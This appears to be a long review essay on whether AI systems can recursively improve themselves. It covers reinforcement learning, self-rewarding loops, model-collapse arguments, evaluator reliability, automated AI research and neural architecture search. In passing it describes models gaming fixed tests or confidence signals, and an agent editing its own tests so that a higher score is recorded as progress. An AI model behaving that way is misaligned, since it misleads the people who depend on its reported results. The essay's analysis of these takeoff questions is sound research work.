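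Greater reliability can amount to a new ability in practice, though. A model that completes each step of a 20-step task 90 percent of the time finishes the whole task 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 82 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by making single steps reliable enough to chain together.

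Experiments on combining skills give mixed results. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work in which models learned two functions separately and then, through reinforcement learning, learned to apply one to the output of the other. But *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) found almost no such progress in a model that had seen only single-step programs. The model wrote no correct two-step program for any of 500 tasks, even with 512 attempts at each, so the training had nothing to reward. Tasks that need an entirely new skill are harder still. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on basic skills helped little with them.

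Experiments with longer training give some support to the more optimistic view. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models made almost no progress on programming puzzles and simulations for a long time, and then their success rate jumped. The paper interprets this as the discovery of new procedures. In one case, training after the jump made performance collapse. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a smaller effect. Sustained training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting. In a separate test, the base model, given 64 attempts, could solve all 29 problems that had seemed solvable only after training.

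A token-by-token comparison complicates both positions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from a high school mathematics competition. Training raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions changed about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Sampling that favored answers to which the base model already assigned high probability brought no gain, so simple sharpening does not explain the improvement.

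With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61 percent, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination of the two solved 67.5 percent. The trained model's choices were therefore useful in ways that its pass@256 score did not show, although Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created new lines of reasoning.

Comparisons like these also depend on the token limit for each answer. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows that a token limit can create or hide the point where the base model overtakes the trained one, because it can cut off far more of one model's answers than the other's. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the trained model's answers were on average twice as long as the base model's, so the limit may have lowered the trained model's score.

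Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When they first trained the models on a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models'. At this size, it seems that ordinary training mostly makes models more reliable, and that they gain new abilities more easily when they are given new information. It is not yet known whether much larger models and longer runs have the same limit.

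### Self-made problems and verdicts

Some methods generate the problems as well as the answers. In R-Zero (2025), one copy of a model, the Challenger, writes math problems, and another copy, the Solver, attempts each one several times. Training treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when about half of the Solver's attempts match that answer, which favors problems at the edge of the Solver's ability.

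Harder problems make the vote less reliable. The share of correct labels fell from 79 percent in R-Zero's first round to 63 percent in its third. When the most common answer is wrong, the vote marks that answer correct and rejects the right one, so training on that problem makes the Solver worse. Absolute Zero, a related method, avoids the vote by running code to check answers. Chen and colleagues report that even with reliable labels, Challengers can settle into a narrow range of problems that earn rewards but teach the Solver little.

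In self-rewarding training, introduced in 2024, the model judges its own answers directly. It writes several responses to a request, scores them, and is trained to prefer the highest-scoring ones. The updated model then writes and scores responses in the next round. In meta-rewarding, the model also compares its own judgments and is trained on the better ones.

These judges can be good enough to help. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model judge each of its own answers repeatedly, and kept a verdict only when enough of the judgments agreed. The verdicts were better than chance and became more accurate as the required agreement rose. By the filtering rule, verdicts this accurate should be enough for some improvement.

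But the rule applies to each question separately, and a judge that beats chance overall can still favor the wrong answer on some questions. Chen and colleagues describe research on self-rewarding models in which rewards tied to confidence favored the mistakes the model was most confident about. Repeated training would make the model more accurate on most questions but more consistently wrong on those where the judge favors the wrong answer. More votes from the same model do not correct an error it makes every time.

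### Better selection or more data

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, changed the filter on synthetic data while holding the amount of data fixed. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write complete video games from short descriptions, starting with 111 reference projects. In each round the model wrote new games, and they kept those that a game engine could launch without errors. In genres the model had not trained on, 8.8 percent of its games launched at first.

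After one round, with 67 of its own working games added to the reference projects, the rate was 13.6 percent. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the round with a lenient check that had accepted 887 of 888 games, only 73 of which launched. They again added 67 games, but 54 were broken, and the rate was 8.6 percent, no better than at the start. When they added only eight games, all working, the rate was still 11.3 percent.

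Three rounds with the strict filter raised the launch rate to 42.2 percent. The games also matched their descriptions more often, although the filter did not test for this. Part of the gain came from the model becoming a better source of data. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with 67 games from a later version of the model, the launch rate was 22.4 percent instead of 13.6 percent. This meets the definition of recursive self-improvement on a small scale, though a launch rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

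They also measured the two kinds of checking mistake separately, on programming problems. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs had no measurable effect as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Filling a quarter of the set with wrong programs lowered performance by 1.6 percentage points. The filtering rule predicts this difference, because a checker that passes no wrong answers leaves only right ones, however many right answers it rejects.

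More data can even make a model improve less. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model that checked its own math solutions gained less from training on every solution it had accepted than from training on only the first accepted one for each problem. The share of synthetic data is also a poor guide to whether training will help. AlphaZero and the OLMo-2 models both trained entirely on their own outputs, but AlphaZero became stronger than any human player while the OLMo-2 models got worse. AlphaZero learned from the results of its games, which the rules decided, whereas the OLMo-2 models trained on unfiltered text and had no comparable information about which of their texts were good.

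## Does the collapse argument apply to automated research?

Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, makes a popular version of the argument that model collapse rules out a takeoff. Pickering accepts that AI systems already help to build their successors by writing code, generating data and testing outputs. But models that train on their own outputs without enough outside correction drift away from reality, so Pickering concludes that they cannot build themselves into general intelligence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

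1. A takeoff requires AI to improve AI.
2. AI would do this by learning from its own products.
3. A system that learns from its own products degrades.
4. Therefore, a takeoff will not happen this way.

The first premise is true by definition, since a takeoff is growth that speeds up because AI is improving AI. The other two are each plausible, but only if "learning from its own products" means something different in each. There is good evidence that a model degrades when it is trained to imitate its own unchecked text, but most AI research does not work like that. A takeoff would certainly involve AI learning from its own products if these include anything AI has produced, such as code and experimental results, but AlphaZero shows that this kind of learning need not cause degradation.

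*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats model collapse and unreliable self-evaluation as two separate obstacles to self-improvement. Collapse comes from the training data, so it would harm even a system that understood itself perfectly. A system that never trained on its own text would avoid collapse but could still fail by misjudging its own changes.

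Pickering also argues that language describes the world incompletely, so a system trained only on language has the same gaps. This argument is reasonable for a model that learns only from text, but weaker for an agent that runs programs, because the agent can measure how long a program takes to run even if nobody has written about it.

### How Zenil's argument changed

*Large Language Models As Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the most detailed mathematical treatment of the argument and is the source of the copying calculation above. Its claims changed a great deal during the year.

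In an early 2026 version of the paper, Hector Zenil called a system that learns only from its own output "the crucial case for the Singularity hypothesis", the singularity being the end point of a takeoff. He thought it more realistic that an AI would start with human data and become more autonomous, so that the share of real data in its training fell toward zero, and he argued that collapse would follow. The second premise therefore assumes that an AI that needs less human help will also learn less from the outside world.

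Zenil exempted from this version of the argument systems that learn under fixed rules with a reliable outside check, such as game-playing programs. He kept the exemption narrow, arguing that open-ended subjects have no perfect verifier, that a learned verifier would collapse along with the model, and that the model would find ways to cheat a simple fixed test. But by the filtering rule in the previous section, an imperfect verifier can still raise accuracy. And a clock that times training runs does not learn from the model, so it cannot collapse with it.

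In the later version, Zenil and colleagues say two such formulations were too strong. One was the claim that the share of real data must stay above some fixed minimum. The earlier example of a slowly shrinking share shows why this is wrong. The other, discussed below, concerned information theory.

They also stop treating self-training as the mechanism of takeoff, since Good's argument was about designing better machines. They now argue that self-improvement needs something besides copying to determine which changes are better. They say that a model that writes faster code and runs it against a trusted benchmark "has a real improvement signal". This describes automated AI research, so the later version no longer supports the second premise.

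Zenil and colleagues still say in their subtitle that the singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", their term for building explicit structures, such as programs, equations or causal models, and testing what follows from them. Any system that does this qualifies, including an ordinary neural network. A coding agent that rewrites training code and measures the result seems to qualify already, at least for that task. They leave open whether present systems can do it reliably across many subjects, and they give no date or probability for a singularity, so the subtitle claims more than their argument supports.

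### Working without people or without evidence

The later version separates two kinds of independence that the early version conflated. A system is autonomous if it needs little human labor. It is closed, in the sense that matters for collapse, if its training targets, evidence and evaluator all come from the same family of models. An agent that ran experiments for months without human help, but learned from measurements, proof checkers and physical instruments, would be autonomous but not closed.

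Human involvement protects against collapse only if the humans check the models' answers against outside evidence. If a lab's staff approve each new model because the previous model rated its answers highly, no outside evidence enters the loop.

Chen and colleagues use "closed" differently from Zenil, which can cause confusion. They classify self-improvement methods by what they improve and by who validates the result. A person may review every change, a person may audit a loop that scores itself automatically, or nobody may review it. They call the last case a closed loop. A theorem-proving system that runs unattended with a sound proof checker is therefore closed in their sense but open in Zenil's.

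Zenil and colleagues distinguish three kinds of loop. In a closed distributional loop, each model learns to match its predecessor's outputs. In an externally evaluated loop, the model may produce nearly all the candidates, but a rule, test or measurement selects among them. In a mechanism-seeking loop, the system proposes an explanation, works out what it implies beyond the data already seen, and checks those implications.

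They compared the three loops in a small experiment with 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a sequence of zeros and ones. Each loop inferred the rule from the first eight digits and added one more digit in each of 14 cycles. The closed loop generated each added digit from its current best guess at the rule. The second loop received the true digit at a random position. The third chose the position where its leading candidate rules disagreed most and received the true digit there.

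| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own prediction | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| True digit at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| True digit at the most informative position | 100% | 48 of 48 |

All three loops were perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so checking for consistency would not have revealed that the first was barely better than chance. Choosing what to ask also sped up learning, which took about five cycles on average, compared with seven for random positions.

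The experiment illustrates the distinction but is far from a test of AI research. The loops could search a list of 11,250 candidates that included the hidden rules, whereas no researcher has a complete list of possible training methods. The outside source also supplied correct digits, which help more than a score for a proposed change would.

### Copying outputs and keeping changes

Unchecked data recursion passes on only a sample of a model's outputs, whereas automated research can pass on code, which computers copy exactly. If an agent changes three lines of a 2,000-line training script, copying adds no errors to the other 1,997, however many generations follow. The next model can also train on the original human data. Harm can still spread indirectly, for example if every later model uses a faster training method that makes it worse at rare cases.

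Unlike plain imitation, a research loop usually keeps a change only if a measured score improves. If the score is accurate, a loop that always follows this rule can stall but cannot get worse by that measure. An inaccurate score removes this protection.

Mistakes are easier to undo in code than in a trained model. If the twentieth change to a script is harmful, an agent can often remove it and keep the other 19. Training spreads what a model learns across billions of parameters, so developers usually cannot remove one harmful thing it learned without affecting the rest. They can restore an earlier copy of the model, but they also lose any improvements made since. In both cases, a person or a test has to detect the mistake first.

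Automated research also differs from data recursion in that an experiment can give a result the model did not predict, while a model that trains on its own text receives only what it already contained. According to the most general form of the collapse argument, this difference cannot matter much.

### The objection from information theory

The data-processing inequality is a theorem about what processing can do to information. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

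I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

A successor trained only on a model's text cannot contain more information about the world than the model did. In an early version of the paper, Zenil concluded from this that intelligence cannot grow in a closed loop.

An experiment gives the successor a second source of information about the world. If E is the result of the experiment, the limit becomes I(X;Y,E), the information in the model and the result together, which can be larger than I(X;Y). Even a small increase can be useful. Karpathy's agent found 20 helpful changes in 700 experiments. If every set of 20 had seemed equally likely beforehand, learning which set worked provided about 128 bits, or 16 bytes. This is tiny compared with a training set, but it was the information needed to shorten the training.

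Computation also matters, even without new evidence. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so in the theorem's terms anyone who has the number already has the factors, but most people would have to work them out. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, but AlphaZero needed a great deal of computation to play well. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. By this measure, computation can create information.

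Zenil and colleagues tested the same idea by giving programs only the first 16 digits of each sequence and varying how many candidate rules a program could search. With the largest search, averaging the predictions of every rule that fitted the 16 digits gave 74.8 percent accuracy on the next 64. A small neural network trained on the same digits reached 54.4 percent. This comparison favors the search, because the researchers chose which kinds of rules it would consider. But a larger search improved the predictions without any new observations.

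The early version claimed that a preference for short programs lets a learner escape the inequality. The later version withdraws that claim. The theorem still holds, but it sets an upper limit and does not show how close any particular method comes to it.

Many machine-learning experiments combine the two replies. A training run is a computation whose result depends on the code, the data and the random numbers used. A mind with unlimited reasoning ability could in principle predict that result, but any real researcher learns something from it. Measuring a program's speed on a new chip can also reveal facts about the hardware that were in neither the model nor its training data.

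### Ranking the evaluators

Any of these replies can fail if the evaluator is bad. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how reliable they are, from formal proof down to a model's opinion of itself:

| Evaluator | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers, type systems | Apply to few tasks |
| Execution feedback | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | A faulty program can pass every test |
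| Learned judges | Reward models, language models used as judges | Limited by the judge's own ability |
| Intrinsic signals | A model's confidence, agreement among its answers | Easiest to game |

Across the papers they surveyed, stronger evaluators were associated with stronger self-improvement, which they call a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. The evaluators lower in the table apply to more tasks, which explains why developers use them despite their faults. For example, almost any answer can have a confidence score, but few questions have a machine-checkable proof.

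The evidence on self-criticism, at the bottom of the ranking, is discouraging. Chen and colleagues describe a study called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent, as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round led them to add more new information again. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model may correct a mistake when a user presents it but miss the same mistake in its own answer. Training can reduce this weakness, since some models have learned to criticize and repair their work without an outside critic.

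The ranking compares kinds of evaluator, not particular ones. Carelessly written tests can be worse than a good learned judge, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The ranking also doesn't account for whether an evaluator is independent of the work it checks. If an agent writes both a program and its tests, the tests count as execution feedback, but they may share the program's mistakes.

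Much of AI research can use execution feedback, since code either runs or crashes and a trained model gets a score on a test. This gives it an advantage over research whose results nobody can measure quickly. It also makes the collapse experiments, which used no evaluator, a poor guide to what most research agents will do.

### Cases that fall between the loops

An agent that designs training data does data recursion and automated research at the same time. Suppose it writes a million practice problems, trains a model on them, and keeps the set only if the model does better on an outside test. Training on the problems is data recursion, and choosing the data is automated research. The agent can use the test to reject data that makes the model worse overall. But the test doesn't protect rare abilities that it doesn't measure, so the model could keep losing some variety while its score rises.

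A-Evolve-Training, a system that Chen and colleagues describe, comes close to this. It ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention, changing both the data and the training recipe. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth of about 4,000. Partway through, its internal test scores reached record highs while its external results did not improve. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as a warning. Pickering's claim that current systems do not run experiments or control their own training is no longer true in general, although people still set this system's goal and the range of changes it could make.

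Automated research judged only by another model may contain no outside evidence. If one model proposes an idea, a second reads the resulting paper and approves it, and nobody runs the code, the loop selects for papers that the judge likes. In ResearchArena, a test described by Chen and colleagues, coding agents did research and wrote papers about it. When automated reviewers read only the papers, the best agent's work matched the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. When reviewers could also inspect the code and results, that assessment proved too generous.

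A judge from a different company helps, but its errors may still resemble those of the model it judges. Zenil and colleagues compared how 26 language models predicted sequences of digits. One component of the models' deviations from the reference predictions correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. They chose this comparison after an earlier one had shown no difference between families, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds up, two models can agree on a wrong answer more often than independent judges would.

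Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. When both belong to the same line, this is data recursion, even if the student improves a lot. A small model that copies a large one improves because the large one was already better. But by the log-loss calculation, the best possible copy only equals its teacher, so repeated distillation alone cannot improve on the strongest model. It could still help automated research by making capable agents cheaper. If a student did the same work at a tenth of the cost, a lab could run ten times as many agents on the same budget.

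In self-distillation methods such as SDPO, the extra information the teacher sees can add something new to training. But Chen and colleagues report that the student sometimes learns mainly the teacher's style. A teacher that has seen the solution writes shorter, more direct answers, and copying this style can make training unstable.

An agent that edits its own tools may involve no data recursion. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code that connects a language model to its tools, and tests the new versions on outside benchmarks. Because the model's weights don't change, this process can't cause model collapse. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Practical systems rely on test results instead of proof.

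Better tools may help the agent make further edits, in which case the process is recursive self-improvement. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that a change to one component need not improve a system's general ability to do research. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang class nearly all current systems as weak self-improvement, which works within a fixed framework and has diminishing returns. An agent that can edit its own tests could also make them easier and record the higher score as progress.

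### When the evaluator must improve

The skeptic's best remaining argument, which does not depend on model collapse, is that a system needs new and harder tests to keep improving. A fixed standard eventually stops being useful. For example, a test score cannot exceed 100 percent, and a training script's running time cannot fall below zero. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the standard of success. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study the bounded kind.

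Somebody then has to decide whether the new tests are good. If people decide, the loop can run no faster than they can judge the tests. If the system decides, it may choose tests that it already passes or that leave out what matters. A second model could check the tests, but its judgment would need checking too. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that keeping this chain of checks reliable may be harder than producing better candidates.

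Choosing research directions is harder still. In SoundnessBench (Chen et al.), twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and were too optimistic compared with human reviewers. Even a research system that judged proposals accurately would also have to notice when a question is no longer worth pursuing, although work on it still scores well. Ranking evaluators doesn't help with that, because each evaluator takes the question as given.

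Part of the answer is that evaluators can be tested too. Suppose an agent designs 100 low-compute tests for small models and wants to know which of them predict how large models will perform. It can train several large models and compare the results with the tests' predictions. This outside check lets the agent improve its evaluator without relying on its own opinion. A-Evolve-Training did something similar when it used outside results to discover that its internal score had become misleading. However, the method takes a lot of compute and works only where an outside result eventually arrives. It offers little help with judging whether a new line of research will matter in ten years.

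If evaluators don't keep up, progress will probably plateau or be limited by how fast people can write tests. A loop that comes to rely on bad evaluators could also get worse, though for a different reason than a model trained on its own text. Theorems about self-training don't establish how much improvement is possible under fixed evaluators. A takeoff doesn't require endless improvement, so it could still happen if fixed evaluators left enough room for large gains in training methods, architectures and software, and if those gains made the next ones easier to find.

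## Evidence from AutoML and neural architecture search

Researchers were automating parts of AI research long before language models could write useful code. AutoML (automated machine learning) methods make choices that an engineer would otherwise make by hand, such as how strongly a model should adjust to each error during training. The best-known branch of AutoML, neural architecture search (NAS), searches for better neural network designs. Some of these searches tried thousands of designs, so they are a good place to check whether automated research degrades with repetition.

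A NAS system has three parts. The search space is the set of designs it can try. The search method picks the next design from that set. The scoring method estimates how good a design is, usually by training it briefly and measuring its accuracy on data it did not train on. In image classification, people labeled that data beforehand, so the score is based on labels the system did not produce.

### Two early searches

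Zoph and Le (2016) made NAS popular with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small neural network, called the controller, to design other neural networks that classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories.

In each cycle, the controller designed a network by making a list of choices. For every layer, these included the size and number of the filters, which detect patterns in an image, and the earlier layers that would supply its input. A program built the network, trained it on 45,000 photographs for 50 epochs (full passes through the data) and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. Reinforcement learning then made the controller more likely to repeat those choices if the accuracy was above the recent average, and less likely if it was below.

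Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 GPUs, the chips commonly used for this work. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports that the search took three to four weeks, while a later survey with the same main title (2023) reports two weeks. The search therefore used roughly 11,000 to 22,000 GPU-days. The best network misclassified 4.47 percent of the test photographs. When Zoph and Le widened it by hand, adding 40 filters to each layer, the error fell to 3.65 percent, compared with 3.46 percent for the best human design in their comparison.

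*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with a simple form of evolution. The search began by training and scoring 100 random designs. In each cycle, it drew 25 designs at random from the population, copied the most accurate one and made a random change to the copy, such as swapping one operation for another. It then trained the new design for 25 epochs, added it to the population and discarded the oldest member. Discarding the oldest instead of the worst gives some protection against lucky scores, because a design's lineage survives only if its descendants also score well.

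The search by Real and colleagues trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days. They enlarged the best network, AmoebaNet-A, and trained it on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection than the one used in the search. It set a record there of 83.9 percent accuracy, though much of that accuracy came from the network's size. At a size similar to NASNet-A, an earlier network found by reinforcement learning, AmoebaNet-A scored 82.8 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for NASNet-A.

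In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, evolution improved faster at first, but both methods seemed to approach the same maximum accuracy. Both methods also used the same search space. People had fixed the overall network as a stack of repeated blocks, called cells, and the methods could change only what was inside two types of cell.

### The random-search tests

Researchers soon used weight sharing to cut the compute for a NAS search from thousands of GPU-days to a few. They trained one large network that contained every candidate design, then scored each candidate using only its part of the network. A popular method called DARTS blended the possible operations and adjusted the blend by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the network itself.

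It was unclear how much the search methods contributed. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested this by choosing designs at random from the search space that DARTS used. One version stopped training weak designs early, and another used weight sharing. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 included these results:

| Method | How it chooses designs | Average test error | Search cost (GPU-days) |
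|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 2.55% | 3,150 |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| DARTS, rerun | Gradient descent | 2.78% | 10 |
| Random, weight sharing | Chance | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| Random, early stopping | Chance | 3.03% | 9 |

Random search with weight sharing came within 0.07 percentage points of DARTS using about the same amount of compute, although its average error over six separate searches was slightly worse, at 2.92 percent. The two searches that used the most compute had the lowest errors, but they used different search spaces, so the table does not show how much their search methods helped. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent NAS papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

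A second test used Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Random search with weight sharing reached a perplexity of 55.5 (lower is better) and DARTS reached 55.9, but a repeat of the random search reached 56.5, so chance could explain the difference. Zoph and Le had used the same collection to design a replacement for the LSTM, a standard component of networks that process sequences. Their design reached 62.4 and beat the LSTMs of the time, but an ordinary LSTM later reached 57.3 with better training techniques.

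In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) found that training techniques mattered more than search in image classification too. They tested eight NAS methods on five datasets and compared each with the average random design from its own search space. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the search did worse than the random average. The largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points. Better training, including longer runs and altered copies of the photographs, improved random designs by more than 3 points.

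The narrowness of the search space explains much of this. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space, and the designs' accuracy ranged only from 96.18 to 97.56 percent, with an average of 97.03. A search that found the best of these every time would beat the average by only about half a point. Random search can get most of that gain. Twenty random picks have an 88 percent chance of including a design from the best tenth, and if the scores follow a bell curve, that tenth begins only about a quarter of a point below the best design.

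Changing the random seed used in training moved a design's accuracy by 0.13 points on average, which makes the best designs hard to tell apart. When Yang and colleagues replaced the available operations with deliberately poor ones, accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the stack of cells, which people had designed. These tests are strong evidence that elaborate search is of little use in narrow spaces, but they provide little evidence about spaces in which most designs fail.

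### Wider search spaces

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search that began with empty programs instead of ready-made network parts. An evolutionary algorithm randomly edited the programs and selected those that performed best on small learning tasks. The search produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, though neither was supplied as a component. When it started from an existing algorithm, it adapted that algorithm to the task, for example by adding a gradually falling learning rate when the task required fast learning. These results were mostly rediscoveries, but the search space was so large and contained so few working programs that random search would have been a poor strategy.

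Other searches at Google started with strong human designs and produced improvements that lasted longer. The Evolved Transformer (2019) came from a search that began with the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It matched a large Transformer's translation quality with about 38 percent fewer parameters. Primer (2021) came from a search over the low-level operations in a Transformer's code. Most of its benefit came from two small changes, one of which was squaring the output of a common function inside the network. In one test with 500-million-parameter models, Primer cut the compute needed for training to a quarter. NVIDIA later used the squared function in its Nemotron-4 language models.

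Program search also produced Lion (2023), an optimizer, or rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Lion moves every parameter by the same amount, using a running average of past adjustments only to choose the direction, up or down. It needs less memory than Adam, the usual choice, because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two. Google used Lion in its search advertising system, although Lion had little or no advantage over Adam in some other settings.

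Few architecture changes transfer well. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase. Most brought no meaningful improvement, and those that did were mainly minor or had been developed in that codebase. People had designed most of these changes, so poor transfer is a problem for architecture research in general, not just for automated search.

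### Language models as designers

All of this work predates 2025. In more recent systems, a language model proposes designs by writing code, so the search space can include almost any network the model can program. Older methods can still help refine the result. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents examine a dataset and propose up to eight designs per round. A conventional search then replaces parts of the best design. On images projected onto a sphere, the agents' design had an error of 45.08 percent, which the conventional search reduced to 38.71 percent.

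The best-known recent system is ASI-Arch. Its developers introduced it in July 2025 as "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research" and claimed to have found a scaling law for scientific discovery. A later revision, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses more modest language. ASI-Arch searches for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another, needs four times as much computation when the text doubles in length, while linear attention needs only twice as much.

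One agent reads notes on earlier experiments and on about 100 human papers, then writes a new design. Another agent trains it as a 20-million-parameter model, correcting the code if it crashes, and a third writes an analysis for the next round. Each design's score gives equal weight to training loss, benchmark results and a language model's rating. In 1,773 experiments, 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and called 105 of them state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters.

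The best of the five scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet on average across 14 tests, compared with a gain of 0.34 for Mamba2, a strong human-designed architecture. One of the five scored below Mamba2 overall. The five averaged 0.77 points above DeltaNet on tests used during the search, but only 0.29 above it on six new tests. The five also processed 18 to 32 percent fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet during training and needed 42 to 99 percent more memory. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet might have closed some of the gap with equal computing time.

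Critics suspected that random variation explained some of ASI-Arch's gains. The final models were trained on 15 billion tokens of text. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates comparisons between architectures at around 1.3 billion parameters, even with 100 billion training tokens.

The evidence for the claimed scaling law was also weak. The claim was based on the number of state-of-the-art designs, which rose almost in a straight line as the experiments continued. But a search that learned nothing and succeeded in a constant 6 percent of attempts would produce the same line and about the same total. The average score of the 50 best designs also kept rising, which is better evidence of progress, although the top 50 of a growing collection would improve somewhat by chance.

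ASI-Arch also appears to have found something useful. When the system turned patterns from its best designs into general rules and applied them to three other model families, the selected variants beat their baselines by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points. However, a language model attributed 49 percent of the ideas in the 105 best designs to human papers, 45 percent to the system's earlier experiments and only 7 percent to original invention.

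### When an agent runs out of ideas

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent through about 100 experiments over ten weeks. They asked it to improve an unusual image classifier that started at 69.67 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The agent's first successful change, adding a standard type of layer, brought 21 of the 27 percentage points it eventually gained. Progress then slowed, and in one stretch of 29 experiments only six changes helped, by an average of 0.17 points.

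Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to research papers and encouraged it to change the network's code instead of mainly adjusting settings. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5 to 76 percent, and accuracy rose from 95.10 to 96.59 percent, eliminating 30 percent of the remaining errors. The agent used the same underlying model throughout, so the earlier plateau was not the limit of that model's ability. Because several things changed at once in a single run, it is unclear which mattered most.

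The agent stalled again on ImageNet, where 18 experiments raised accuracy only from 77.65 to 77.91 percent. In its notes, it recommended a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but it usually tried another small variation instead. Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame their own rule of keeping a change only if it immediately improved the score. This rule discourages new approaches that need several steps to raise the score.

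Some earlier findings did not transfer either. Blending pairs of training images hurt the small model on CIFAR-10 but helped a larger one on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The agent had carried the old settings over and rechecked them only after the researchers told it to.

### A search that retrains its own designer

Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) combined architecture search with data recursion in *From Memorization to Creativity*. They had a 7-billion-parameter language model write small image classifiers, trained each classifier for one epoch on CIFAR-10, and kept those that reached 40 percent accuracy and were not near-copies of earlier designs. They fine-tuned the language model on these designs and the original human-curated ones, then repeated the process for 22 cycles.

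| Cycle | Designs that ran | Average accuracy after one epoch | Trained designs reaching 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% | 28.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 37.7% | 38.0% |
| 18 | 59.1% | 51.0% | 96.8% |
| 22 | 41.8% | 49.5% | 92.9% |

The model became much better at proposing designs until about cycle 18, then leveled off. The share of designs that ran fell at the end, which Khalid and colleagues think may be because the model's output had become less varied. This drop is the closest any of these searches came to model collapse, but the share had also dipped early in the run and recovered, so one low cycle is weak evidence of a lasting decline.

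*Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) proves that average quality in such loops does not fall from one cycle to the next, apart from sampling error. The proof assumes that fitting the model to a better set of designs never makes its own designs worse, which is close to assuming the result. The paper's explanation of the plateau is more useful. This kind of loop adjusts only a small set of added parameters, which may be too few to capture everything the good designs have in common.

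They also show why rejecting near-copies helps. If the training set always contains clearly different designs, a model that fits it well cannot put all its probability on a single design. This guarantee weakens as the set grows and rules out only the most extreme loss of variety.

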